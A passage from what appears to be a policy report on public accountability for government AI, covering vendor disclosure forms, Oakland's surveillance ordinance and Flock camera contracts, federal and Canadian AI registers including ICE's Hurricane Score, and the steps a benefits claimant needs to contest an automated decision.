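Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each form on four subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 forms received the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned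 tens of thousands of images without describing them. Ten more named the type of data, such as old permit files, but rarely said which cities it came from. Buyers need to know the city because a model trained on one city's records may work badly in another.

The forms were just as unclear about performance. Twenty-one gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing. A buyer can learn very little from that figure, because the tests may have been easy or the errors may have fallen mostly on people writing in a second language. Another vendor answered the performance question by reporting a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spent writing reports, which would be useful to a manager but doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

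Vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. Many regarded the form as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. One small vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also withheld detail because competitors can read the registry and can use public records laws to obtain much of what a vendor tells an agency privately. Others did not have the answers because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developers had not told them what the training data contained. A frontier developer's secrecy can therefore keep information from a city even when the city's vendor is willing to share what it knows.

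Agencies did not always press for more. One official told the researchers that the programming didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

The vendors in the study had chosen to deal with the coalition, so the wider market may be less open. The researchers also scored only what vendors wrote, so they could not distinguish a vendor that had run no tests from one that had hidden the results. They conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation but is poor evidence of quality, and they recommend adding independent audits and trials. They leave open whether compulsory disclosure would produce fuller answers. Much of the vendors' reluctance was about competitors, so it might help to use a short public form with a confidential annex of test results for the buyer.

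Earlier research suggests the problem predates generative AI. In 2018 the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published the results of open-records requests to 42 American agencies. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, including the training data and the factors behind a decision. Open-records laws generally cover only records an agency already holds, so a resident who asks how a score is calculated may find that the agency doesn't know.

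### When there are few suppliers

An agency that dislikes a vendor's answers can switch only if there are other vendors. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on AI in the British public sector, many of them in or with local councils. One described a market with very few specialist providers, which add their own AI to products councils already use and then charge for it. Another said councils were "at the mercy of vendors" when they asked for changes.

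Lyu and colleagues also report that Microsoft has held contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. They do not say which buyers and products this covers. Palantir's best-known British customers are the health service and the military, so the figure probably covers much more than councils. The interviews are better evidence about councils, although 17 interviewees are too few to represent several hundred authorities.

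A lack of expertise makes councils more dependent on vendors. About 2% of local public-sector staff have a background in digital work or data, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. Some councils have begun to build their own tools, which interviewees said suited local needs better. But building tools requires skilled staff, so the councils that depend most on vendors are likely to be the least able to leave them.

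### Trade secrets in court

A vendor may also refuse to explain its product because the method is a trade secret, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In two American cases, such products affected people's liberty or jobs.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a six-year prison sentence. The sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its maker would not reveal how it weighted the factors, and the defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the calculation. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records behind the score and that the judge had other grounds for the decision. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy.

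Houston's school district used software from the SAS Institute to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and the district could dismiss teachers who scored badly. The teachers could not recalculate their scores because the company kept its formulas secret. They sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

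The cases differ mainly in how much depended on the software. Loomis's judge treated the score as one consideration among several, while a Houston teacher could lose a job largely because of one. Neither court made the vendor reveal its method. The Houston judge reasoned that if a secret formula makes a public decision unfair, the agency should abandon the decision and the vendor can keep its secret. This puts the risk on the agency, which may find that it has paid for a product it cannot lawfully use if it accepted secrecy when it signed the contract. It had far more power to demand an explanation before it paid.

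### Oakland's ordinance, clause by clause

Oakland, California, has one of the strongest prior-approval laws in the United States. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) traces the law to 2013, when the city quietly planned a surveillance centre that would combine more than 700 cameras with licence-plate readers and face recognition. Residents objected, and the council cut the project back. In 2016 the council created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers. It unanimously approved the commission's draft law in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance*. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure.

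1. Early notice: staff must tell the commission's chair before they seek money or proposals for new surveillance technology.
2. Written reports: staff describe how the technology works, what it costs, which alternatives they considered and how it has performed elsewhere. They also draft a legally enforceable policy on who may use the data and how long the city keeps it.
3. Commission review: the commission advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one.
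4. Council vote: the council decides at a public meeting. It must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Annual report: staff report how much data they collected, who received it, what people complained about and whether the technology worked. The council then weighs benefits and costs again, and if it reverses its finding, the city must stop using the technology.
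6. Enforcement: anyone can ask a court to enforce the law. A person whom the city watched in breach of it can claim at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of the breach if that comes to more.

The ordinance also bans some technologies outright, including real-time face recognition and software that predicts crime. Contract terms that conflict with it are void, even if the city has signed a confidentiality agreement. The police therefore cannot use a vendor's trade secrets as a reason not to write the reports.

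These rules involve outsiders unusually early, because the commission hears of a plan before the city asks for bids. But the commission only advises, which places it on the fifth rung of Arnstein's ladder, and the elected council has the power to refuse. The law also provides no method for weighing a solved burglary against a million recorded journeys, so a council that wants a technology can nearly always make the required finding in its favour.

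Set wording can also turn the finding into a formality. In April 2026 the commission reviewed a tool that lets police see a suspect's communications but not their content. In the minutes, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *June 4 PAC Agenda Packet* (2026), the motion to endorse the police report repeats the ordinance's phrase about benefits and costs almost word for word. The commissioners had discussed how often police used the tool and who authorised it, but a resident could not learn from the motion what they had weighed.

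### What happened when the police did not comply

The procedure depends on information from the department that wants the technology. Brian Hofer, then the commission's chair, began asking Oakland police in 2019 for records about their licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars, check the plates against lists of wanted vehicles and store the results. The police told Hofer to file a public records request like anyone else and then did not fully answer it.

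In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead ordered the police to hand over the missing documents. By August the police had produced reports for 2019 and 2020 but admitted that they had done no audits for the three years before. The records showed that the police kept data for two years, although their own policy allowed six months, and that the FBI had more access than the policy permitted.

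Hofer sued the city that September, both as a private individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice, under the clause that lets anyone go to court. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe Devries, blamed misunderstandings rather than obstruction. Either explanation is a problem for the law, because a commission that cannot obtain records lacks the information in them, whatever the department intended.

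Understaffing was part of the problem. The commissioners were volunteers with jobs. The commission had no lawyer or investigator, and its only dedicated employee, Devries, had other duties too. Seattle's privacy programme had 18 staff, three of whom worked full time on that city's surveillance ordinance. Hofer concluded that the Oakland model could not work without an inspector general who could examine the data directly. Five years later, the commission still seemed short of members. Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission's Agenda* (2026) show five members voting at a June meeting that reviewed the latest report on licence-plate readers.

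San Diego has faced a lawsuit similar to Oakland's. La Prensa San Diego reports that campaigners sued the city for failing to follow its own surveillance ordinance, and asked the court to suspend the use of streetlight cameras and police drones until the city complied.

Even so, the Oakland commission has changed decisions. At one of its first meetings, police gave their first public description of the devices they had used since 2006 to locate mobile phones, and the council later required warrants for them. The commission also uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration officers, and the council ended it. Without the 2018 law, Hofer would probably have had much weaker grounds to sue.

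### The vote on Flock cameras

In 2025 the police asked for a new contract with Flock Safety, a company that runs networks of licence-plate readers. Piedmont Exedra reports that the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October and that a council committee split 2–2 in November. In December the full council approved the two-year contract 7–1 after four hours of discussion, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. The contract would keep about 300 cameras in use and add 40.

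The commission lost, but the debate seems to have affected the contract's terms. Kurrant's *Oakland Approves $2.25 Million Contract For Citywide AI Powered Cameras* describes amendments that barred federal agencies and out-of-state police from using Oakland's data.

Councillors may still have voted on poor information. A month earlier, Secure Justice had filed a second lawsuit, accusing the police of misleading the council about whether rival vendors could supply similar technology. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the group asked the court to require competitive bidding. If the allegation is true, the council could not have properly judged whether a better alternative existed, although the ordinance required it to.

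Eight months after Oakland's council voted for the Flock contract, police confirmed that the city administrator had not signed it. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer explained in August that a council vote only authorises the administrator to sign. The reporter guessed that the cameras were running under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. If so, residents had the surveillance without the contract terms that the council had added, because those terms don't bind Flock until the contract is signed.

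The same interview shows the value of annual reports. The 2025 report recorded about 638 million licence plate captures, or roughly 1.7 million a day, and showed that dozens of other agencies had searched the data. The ordinance did not prevent this, but the public might not have known about it otherwise.

### Detroit's exception for emergencies

Detroit's police were already using face recognition when the city council voted on it, so a refusal would have taken it away from them. Councillors are likely to find that harder than refusing something new, because they can be blamed for any crime that the police say face recognition would have solved.

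The city's 2021 ordinance reversed this order by requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. But it lets the police go ahead without approval in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency and the council considers the matter in closed session. The organiser Tawana Petty warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the policy.

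Oakland's law also has an emergency exception that relies on the police's good-faith judgement, but its limits are different. The emergency must involve a danger of death or serious injury, or a threat to evidence about either. Police must stop using the technology when the emergency ends, report to the commission at its next meeting, and return any equipment within seven days unless they seek approval or the council grants more time. A separate exception for events with at least 10,000 people is easier to abuse because a city can have many such events.

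Some exception is reasonable, because police searching for a kidnapped child should not have to wait for a council meeting. Pandey and Saxena treat Detroit's clause as another case of the legibility trap, because officials turned a demand for a binding refusal into a rule they could work around. A simpler explanation is that the police won this discretion through bargaining. In either case, a short deadline and a public report afterwards would still give police most of what they need in an emergency.

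### Local votes on data centres

Residents can also refuse the data centres that AI runs in. These need land, electricity and often water, and local governments commonly control at least the use of land. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities in a growing number of countries organising against large projects over electricity bills, water shortages and environmental damage. Many say that developers consulted them but did not listen. In the United States, lawmakers have proposed a national moratorium on some new data centres until their effects have been assessed.

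A local government can stop a company from building a data centre by refusing permission, but only within its own area. In August 2025 the council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large proposed data centre within the city's limits, and the developer pursued a redesigned version outside them. A town that refuses a data centre also has no say over the models the company trains elsewhere.

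State governments can take this power away, since American cities generally have only the authority that their state allows. Pandey and Saxena note that some jurisdictions have responded to opposition by strengthening public input, while others have moved to override local review. Deciding at state level can be justified, because electricity grids cross city boundaries and a small town could block a project that benefits millions of people. But a state that overrides a town should at least hold its own public vote on the project, because otherwise the override removes the one stage at which residents could refuse.

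An override also weakens the bargaining position of residents who would accept a data centre on the right terms. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, enforceable contracts in which a developer promises things like local jobs or environmental protection, but a developer has little reason to offer much to a community that cannot refuse the project.

### Terms that a contract could carry

A public body can also set conditions in the contract itself. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI in city planning, proposes clauses that limit what a system may decide, give auditors access, govern updates and set an end date. Recent disputes over Flock cameras suggest what such clauses need to cover.

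Forbidden uses should come first. Oakland's amendments are one example, and the city with the repair software could forbid the vendor to use tenants' complaints in eviction cases. Such a ban does little if the city cannot see who uses the data. *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (Gokhale, 2025) reports that an audit in Mountain View, also in California, found that federal agencies had been able to search the city's Flock data without the police department's knowledge. The city then voted to end its contract. Audit access should therefore include the logs of every search and the right to bring in an independent tester, who can sign a confidentiality agreement if the vendor wants to protect its secrets.

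The contract could require the vendor to give a month's notice of any change to the model, describe what changed, and let the city keep the old version while it tests the new one. A vendor that relies on another company's model may get no warning of changes, but it could still promise to pass on what it learns and to repeat an agreed set of tests after each change.

Participation costs money, so somebody has to budget for it. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, suggest contracts that oblige vendors to hold community workshops. They cite Amsterdam's procurement strategy, which requires vendors to show how they will involve citizens throughout a project, though the city was still working out how to judge whether they had done so. A vendor that runs its own workshops has an interest in hearing approval. A better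 contract would set aside a fixed share of its price for an independent organiser and for paying the participants, and would schedule the first meeting while the city can still cancel.

Finally, a city needs a way to stop using a vendor's system. In August 2026, residents of El Cerrito, near Oakland, were demanding that Flock remove cameras still on their streets after the deadline (Bailey, 2026, *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline*). A contract could set a removal date with a daily penalty for missing it, require the vendor to delete the data and prove it, and give the city its records in a format another supplier can use.

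Contract terms give the public limited control because normally only the city and the vendor can enforce them. If a city ignores a breach, its residents can do little. An ordinance like Oakland's partly solves this by putting the main rules into a use policy that anyone can enforce in court. Small councils also have little bargaining power on their own. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public bodies as members, and a vendor would find it much harder to refuse a clause they all demanded.

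### Does prior approval delay useful tools?

Saxena and colleagues say that surveillance ordinances requiring prior approval, which at least 20 American jurisdictions had passed by 2021, have slowed police purchases, and they count this as a success. The police have reason to disagree, since Oakland's department credits licence-plate readers with helping to find missing people and with the arrests of two homicide suspects. If a tool works, each month that a city spends debating it leaves some people worse off, and they are unlikely to know this or to come to the hearing.

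The length of the delay depends on how the law is written. Oakland's commission has 90 days to act before staff can bypass it, existing technology could stay in use while the council considered it, and departments do not need new approval for technology that already has an approved policy. The council approved the Flock contract about two months after the commission opposed it. Nobody has publicly explained the eight-month delay that followed, but one theory is that the city was waiting for the result of a lawsuit. If that is right, the ordinance may have caused some of the delay by making it easier to sue.

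The objection is much stronger when prior approval extends to all AI. Lyu and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of British councils were using or exploring generative AI, often for jobs such as taking minutes. A public vote on each of these uses would waste time and leave less for the systems that matter. Oakland's law avoids this by covering only surveillance and exempting ordinary office equipment. A broader law could apply to systems that help decide who gets benefits or housing, or whom the police visit.

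Moving too quickly can also do harm. In 2019 sheriff's deputies in a neighbouring county stopped Hofer and his brother at gunpoint because a licence-plate reader had wrongly identified their rental car as stolen. A council ought to hear about this kind of risk before it buys the readers, though one mistake does not show that they do more harm than good.

A council worried about delay could quickly approve a tool for six months, with the approval expiring unless councillors vote to renew it after seeing the results. The police would then lose the tool if they failed to report them. Under Oakland's law, by contrast, the police can keep using an approved technology until the council reverses its finding.

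## Public registers of government AI

Few governments have a prior-approval law like Oakland's. More of them keep an AI register, also called an inventory, which lists the AI systems they use and gives some facts about each. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Amsterdam and Helsinki, which launched two of the first registers in 2020, and cites a 2024 report that counted 69 worldwide. Listing a system does not require anyone's approval, so a register informs the public but gives it no vote on whether the system is used.

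Staff at the agency that uses a system fill in its register entry, usually on a form from a central office. The form typically covers the system's name, purpose, users, developer, data and stage of development. It rarely covers appeals, risks or outside evaluation, according to a comparison of 72 countries that Das and colleagues cite. A resident could search a register to find out whether the welfare office scores claims with AI, then use the system's name in a records request or a letter to a politician. They would not normally learn from the register whether the office had scored their own claim.

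### One entry from start to finish

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), lets some people live at home under monitoring while the government decides whether to deport them. Fortune (2024) put their number at nearly 200,000. In February 2019 ICE began using software called the Hurricane Score to estimate which of them were likely to abscond.

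The department's 2025 entry, *Hurricane Score*, describes a model that ICE trained on closed cases to find patterns associated with absconding. An officer reviewing a case gives the model facts about the participant, such as their behaviour in the programme. The model then produces a score from 1 to 5, which the officer may consider, along with other factors, when deciding whether to tighten or relax monitoring.

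| Question on the form | ICE's answer in 2025 | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system produce? | A score for an officer to consider | How often the score is right, and how much officers rely on it |
| What data trained it? | Closed cases from the programme | How many cases, and from which years |
| Which demographic facts does it use? | Sex or gender, and age | How much each one raises a score |
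| Has anyone independent reviewed it? | Yes, the chief AI officer | What the officer, who works for the government, found |
| Do operators receive training? | Yes, sufficient and periodic | What they learn about overruling a score |
| Can a person appeal? | No, because of law, operational limits or government-wide guidance | Which of the three reasons applies |

ICE also conceded that a wrong score might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements.

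A woman in the programme who had to start wearing a GPS tracker after a review could learn from the entry that the score exists and that her age and sex may have affected it. Her lawyer could cite the entry when asking for her file. But she could not find out her score or whether the officer relied on it, and ICE offered no appeal.

A year earlier, in 2024, ICE had answered several of these questions differently. Das and colleagues found that it had named bias as well as false positives among the risks, included country of origin in the demographic data, and described an established process for contesting an outcome. ICE did not explain the changes, so a reader cannot tell whether it had altered the model or only its answers. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department listed the score as retired in July 2026.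 Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution could only guess that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

### What Canadian departments left out

Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) covers all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal institutions. It examines what departments wrote about the software, the office procedures around it and the judgement of the staff who use it. Three of the researchers also worked on the American study.

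About 86% of the systems were for government employees to use. This figure can be misleading because it is based on who operates the software, not whom it affects. For example, a tool that helps border officers decide which travellers to question would count as a system for employees.

The border agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to rank possible matches and flag travellers. The agency disclosed almost nothing about how officers check the results, so the public cannot tell whether officers must screen a flagged traveller or can decide for themselves. Departments often wrote that people make the final decision but seldom explained how staff weigh the AI's output against other evidence.

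The departments were equally brief about training, even for medical and security systems that require both expertise and familiarity with the software. Their accounts of uncertainty varied. Some departments called a system a pilot, some emphasised accuracy and reliability, and many did not mention errors. One department wrote that its software verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", without mentioning problems such as poor images and new kinds of fraud.

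The researchers read only the register, so they cannot say whether departments failed to train their staff. The fields they list do not include one for training or human review, so some of the missing information is probably due to the form, as in Pandey and Saxena's legibility trap. New questions could fix that, but they would not help with systems missing from the register. The researchers could not find Chinook, a well-documented tool for processing visa and permit applications, under that name.

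### How US agencies stopped having to answer

US federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out much everyday AI use because agencies reported common commercial products in a separate file, without describing individual uses. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which writes the federal form, asks agencies more about systems that could seriously affect people. In 2024 agencies had to identify uses that were "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", meaning their output was a principal basis for decisions that significantly affected people's rights, safety or access to critical services. In 2025, under a new administration, OMB merged the two labels into one, "high-impact". Agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals only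 for high-impact uses that were already deployed.

Das and colleagues traced 272 rights- or safety-impacting uses from the 2024 release into the 2025 one. Agencies classed 228 of them as high-impact. The other 44, about one in six, were not subject to the reporting duties for that class. Agencies labelled 16 of these "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which required a written justification. They labelled the remaining 28 "not high-impact", which did not require one, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

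The written justifications were often uninformative too. The Justice Department justified all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category with the same sentence, which restated the official definition. Similar systems could also be classified differently. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appeared twice in 2025, and one office in the department called it high-impact while another did not.

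An agency can be right to reclassify a system, for instance if it has narrowed the system's use. Ratings also probably moved in both directions, since 143 of the 1,045 traced uses with the lowest rating in 2024 did not keep an equivalent rating. But an agency that lowers its own rating of a system exempts itself from the hardest questions, and outsiders cannot check whether the change was right unless the agency gives a specific reason.

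Even when agencies give reasons, they can be weak. According to Just Security, a website on law and policy, the Department of Homeland Security decided that some uses of AI did not affect rights because a person reviewed the output. But people tend to defer to automated results, and the output could still contribute to a prosecution.

Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 deployed high-impact entries (45%), 94 of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs. They reported that operator training was in place for only 18% of high-impact entries.

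OMB had also dropped a question from 2024 about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The timing was poor, because in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

### Why missing identifiers matter

The federal inventories lack a permanent identifier that stays with an AI system when its name changes. The 2024 file contained no identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 entries in 2025 had no identifier. Agencies also renamed systems, so even checking whether an agency still uses last year's fraud detector can require investigation.

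Das and colleagues first linked entries with identical identifiers or matching titles. Software then scored each possible pair of the remaining entries from 0 to 1 on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices. A researcher reviewed the most likely pairs, since the scores alone could not establish a match.

| Earlier title | Later title | Similarity | Researcher's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
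| Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype) | Taxpayer 90 | 0.51 | Same system |
| Climate Change Assessment Tool | DHS Asset Assessment Tool | 0.48 | Different systems |
| NIH Grants Virtual Assistant | NBS Virtual Assistant | 0.56 | Uncertain |

The method matched 1,332 uses listed in 2024 to entries from 2025, which left about 800 of the 2024 entries without a match. Agencies may have retired, renamed, merged or split those systems. The 44 reclassified uses therefore come only from the matched entries, and the true number could be higher.

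Without a link to the old entry, readers also can't see which answers have been dropped. In 2024 Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data blank. The Justice Department, by contrast, filled in many answers it had previously omitted. Across four questions that appeared on both years' forms, Justice supplied 89% of the new answers and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the dropped ones, so changes in the inventory mostly reflected how two departments filled in the form.

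Readers cannot tell from the latest release alone whether an answer disappeared because OMB removed the question, the agency reclassified the system, staff left the box blank, or the system itself changed.

### Visibility and contestability

If an agency fixed all of this and published complete, traceable entries, the woman with the GPS tracker would know much more about the Hurricane Score but still have no way to challenge it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes procedural visibility from public contestability. Procedural visibility lets the state see what AI it runs, who is responsible for it and how they reviewed it. Public contestability means that people can learn that AI influenced a decision and can challenge it.

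The difference often depends on who can invoke a rule. An agency duty binds a public body but gives the affected person nothing to invoke, while an affected-person right is one that the person can use. Gaikwad and colleagues test laws, orders and plans with four questions:

1. Who is affected?
2. What harm is tracked?
3. Where can a person complain?
4. Who has authority to correct it?

A document that answers only the first two questions provides visibility, and answering the last two as well adds contestability. ICE's 2025 entry partly answers the first two by naming the programme's participants and mentioning false positives. On complaints, it reports only that no appeal is available.

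### What North Carolina's rules let a person do

Gaikwad and colleagues applied their questions to North Carolina. They analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI. The table gives their results for four of the state's documents as of September 2026.

| Document | Status | Where can a person complain? | Who can correct it? |
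|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework | In effect as an internal direction | Not specified | The agency, but nobody outside can enforce this |
| Executive Order No. 24 | In effect | No procedure for individuals | Agency oversight teams, with no binding correction for individuals |
| Statewide AI roadmap | Advisory | A proposed feedback channel that staff read | Nobody with a binding duty; a person makes final benefits decisions |
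| 2024 law on AI-generated sexual images | In effect | To the police or a civil court | Courts and prosecutors |

The state had already required its agencies to keep inventories and set up oversight teams. The framework also requires agencies to notify people AI may affect, but it expressly creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues found that no AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision was in effect. The strongest remedies were against private offenders who make sexual images.

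Disclosure came first partly because it was easier. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but a new right to sue has to go through the legislature, where two AI bills with enforcement provisions had stalled in committee. Existing offices can also keep an inventory, while a complaints process needs staff and legal authority. One council member said the roadmap has recommendations, whereas the budget "has mandates".

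People in North Carolina who lose public assistance can still appeal, first at a county hearing, then at a state hearing and then in court, and they may win without knowing that AI was involved. That weakens the claim that they have no recourse, but people who don't know about the software have little reason to question it. The research covers only one state, leaves out some 2026 legislation and includes no interviews with residents.

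Gaikwad and colleagues worry that inventories could win public trust before any protection exists, and that legislators might then treat the problem as solved. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and say they have not shown that it happens. The roadmap's deadlines offer a test. They are December 2026 for a feedback mechanism, March 2027 for disclosure of AI in benefits decisions, and June 2027 for a progress report. The worry will look justified if officials cite their public lists as a reason to delay enforceable rights, and much weaker if the legislature creates those rights in 2027.

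### What journalists, auditors and legislators have done with registers

Registers are more useful to people who already have some power. Journalists, for example, have used the DHS inventory repeatedly. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that in January 2026 the inventory gave the first official confirmation that the Japanese company NEC supplied the face recognition for immigration officers' Mobile Fortify app. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* adds that ICE was using the app while still developing protocols to monitor it. Critics could quote ICE's own answer in the inventory, which is harder for an agency to dismiss than an anonymous leak.

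Reporters can also find out what an agency has removed. FedScoop compared an earlier DHS inventory with copies on the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found that the department had deleted several references to AI tools. In July 2026, FedScoop found that Customs and Border Protection had lowered the risk rating of a mobile identity tool and erased its answers about the tool's risks. Tom Bowman, of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said that a system's file contains less information when DHS lowers its risk rating.

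Auditors have a more formal role. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, reviewed 20 AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. An audit of completeness has limits, though. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February the GAO found the required information in the latest inventory from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), but that the inventory had little detail on how well the enforcement tools worked. By October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) had concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department was failing even the administration's minimal standards.

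Campaigners and legislators have used this information to demand that DHS stop using certain systems. The coalition letter *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (The Advocates for Human Rights, 2024) cited the inventory among its sources. That December, legislators drew on advocates' research in a letter that named the Hurricane Score, and asked DHS to suspend or cancel its AI until proper guidelines were in place (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024).

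According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, DHS shut down several programmes by the end of 2024, including software that looked for fraud in asylum applications. The department kept the Hurricane Score for another year and a half. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that pressure may have contributed to the closures, and a register would have been only one of several causes.

People who use public registers depend on timely entries. ICE had been using an AI translation tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed, so nobody could have used the inventory to question the tool during that time.

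### Which design changes would give people power

The American and North Carolina studies propose specific changes. The Canadian researchers do not, but they argue that scrutiny should start with a register rather than end there.

| Proposed change | Study | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifiers, links between renamed or merged entries, and a log of changed questions | US federal | Better records |
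| A reason whenever a use enters or leaves the high-impact class | US federal | Better records, with a specific claim for critics to dispute |
| Different labels for answers that are blank, pending, no longer required or legally withheld | US federal | Better records |
| Details of when staff review an output, what they see and whether they can reject it | US federal | Better records |
| The affected groups and the appeal route in each entry, with complaints linked to the system | North Carolina | Makes an existing appeal easier to use |
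| A named office for feedback, with stated powers and a deadline for replies | North Carolina | Power to challenge, if the office can change a decision |
| Agency duties turned into rights that a person can enforce through a complaint or in court | North Carolina | Power to challenge |

Gaikwad and colleagues also want governments to apply the four questions to each rule as they draft it, to name the law or contract that will enforce it, and to make one agency responsible for harms with no obvious culprit. These steps would expose gaps before a rule takes effect, but someone would still have to fill them.

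Better records are worth having for their own sake, and permanent identifiers would take little effort to add. Whether to ask more questions is harder to decide, because people filling in long forms tend to leave blanks or use stock phrases. When OMB let agencies choose AI techniques from a fixed list in 2025, 99% of entries named one, compared with 44% in 2023, when agencies used their own words. But a category such as "classical machine learning" is less informative than the name of the actual method. A sensible compromise would be to keep the form short for a tool that summarises reports and ask for full answers about any system that helps decide what happens to a person, however the agency classifies it.

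A register gives outsiders the power to challenge a system only if they can trigger a consequence. OMB told agencies to stop using any deployed high-impact system that did not meet its minimum safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS did not publish its updated answers until July, and the inventory gave people assessed by those systems no way to enforce the deadline. A legislature could ban an agency from using a system on anyone until the system's entry was complete, and let those people ask a court to enforce the ban, much as Oakland does with its surveillance rules.

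## Notice, explanation and appeal for the affected person

A complete register entry would tell claimants how a welfare office's software works. A claimant who has been refused also needs to know what the software did in their own case and to reach somebody who can correct a mistake. Appeals let people contest decisions in this way, and most welfare systems had them long before agencies used AI. But each appeal usually decides only one person's case.

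### Six steps from refusal to correction

Suppose a welfare office refuses a cleaner's claim for housing benefit because its software has added her brother's wages to her household income. He moved out in March, but one database still lists him at her address. She has to get through six steps before the office pays her.

The applicant first has to learn that the office used software. Her refusal letter carries an official's name and gives her no reason to suspect that a database was involved. She can appeal anyway, but Gaikwad and colleagues point out that an appeal is hard to use without notice that AI played a part. She may use her appeal to describe her hardship when the problem is an old address in the database.

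Next, she needs to know the reasons for the decision. Being told "Household income exceeds the limit" doesn't help her, even though it accurately describes the office's record. With a more complicated model, the office itself may not know the reasons because the vendor keeps its formula secret, as the supplier of Houston's teacher scores did.

She then needs to see the data to find the error. Here one fact is false, and she can disprove it with her brother's new lease. A risk score is harder to contest because every fact behind it may be true. If the software rates her as likely to commit fraud, she cannot prove that she won't.

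She also has to file in time. In Germany, for example, claimants usually have one month to object to a benefits decision. Under European Union data protection law, an organisation has a month to answer a request for personal data, and it can take two more in complicated cases. She may therefore miss the deadline if she waits for the data because she doesn't know that she can object first and send her reasons later.

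If she files in time, her appeal has to reach a reviewer with authority to change the result. A call-centre worker may only be able to confirm that the letter matches the record. A more senior official may have the power to overrule the software but look only at the record she is disputing.

Finally, the office has to correct both the decision and the data behind it. If the reviewer grants the benefit but leaves her brother in the database, the software may refuse her again next year. Other claimants whose relatives have moved out will still have the same problem.

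### Automated decisions under the GDPR

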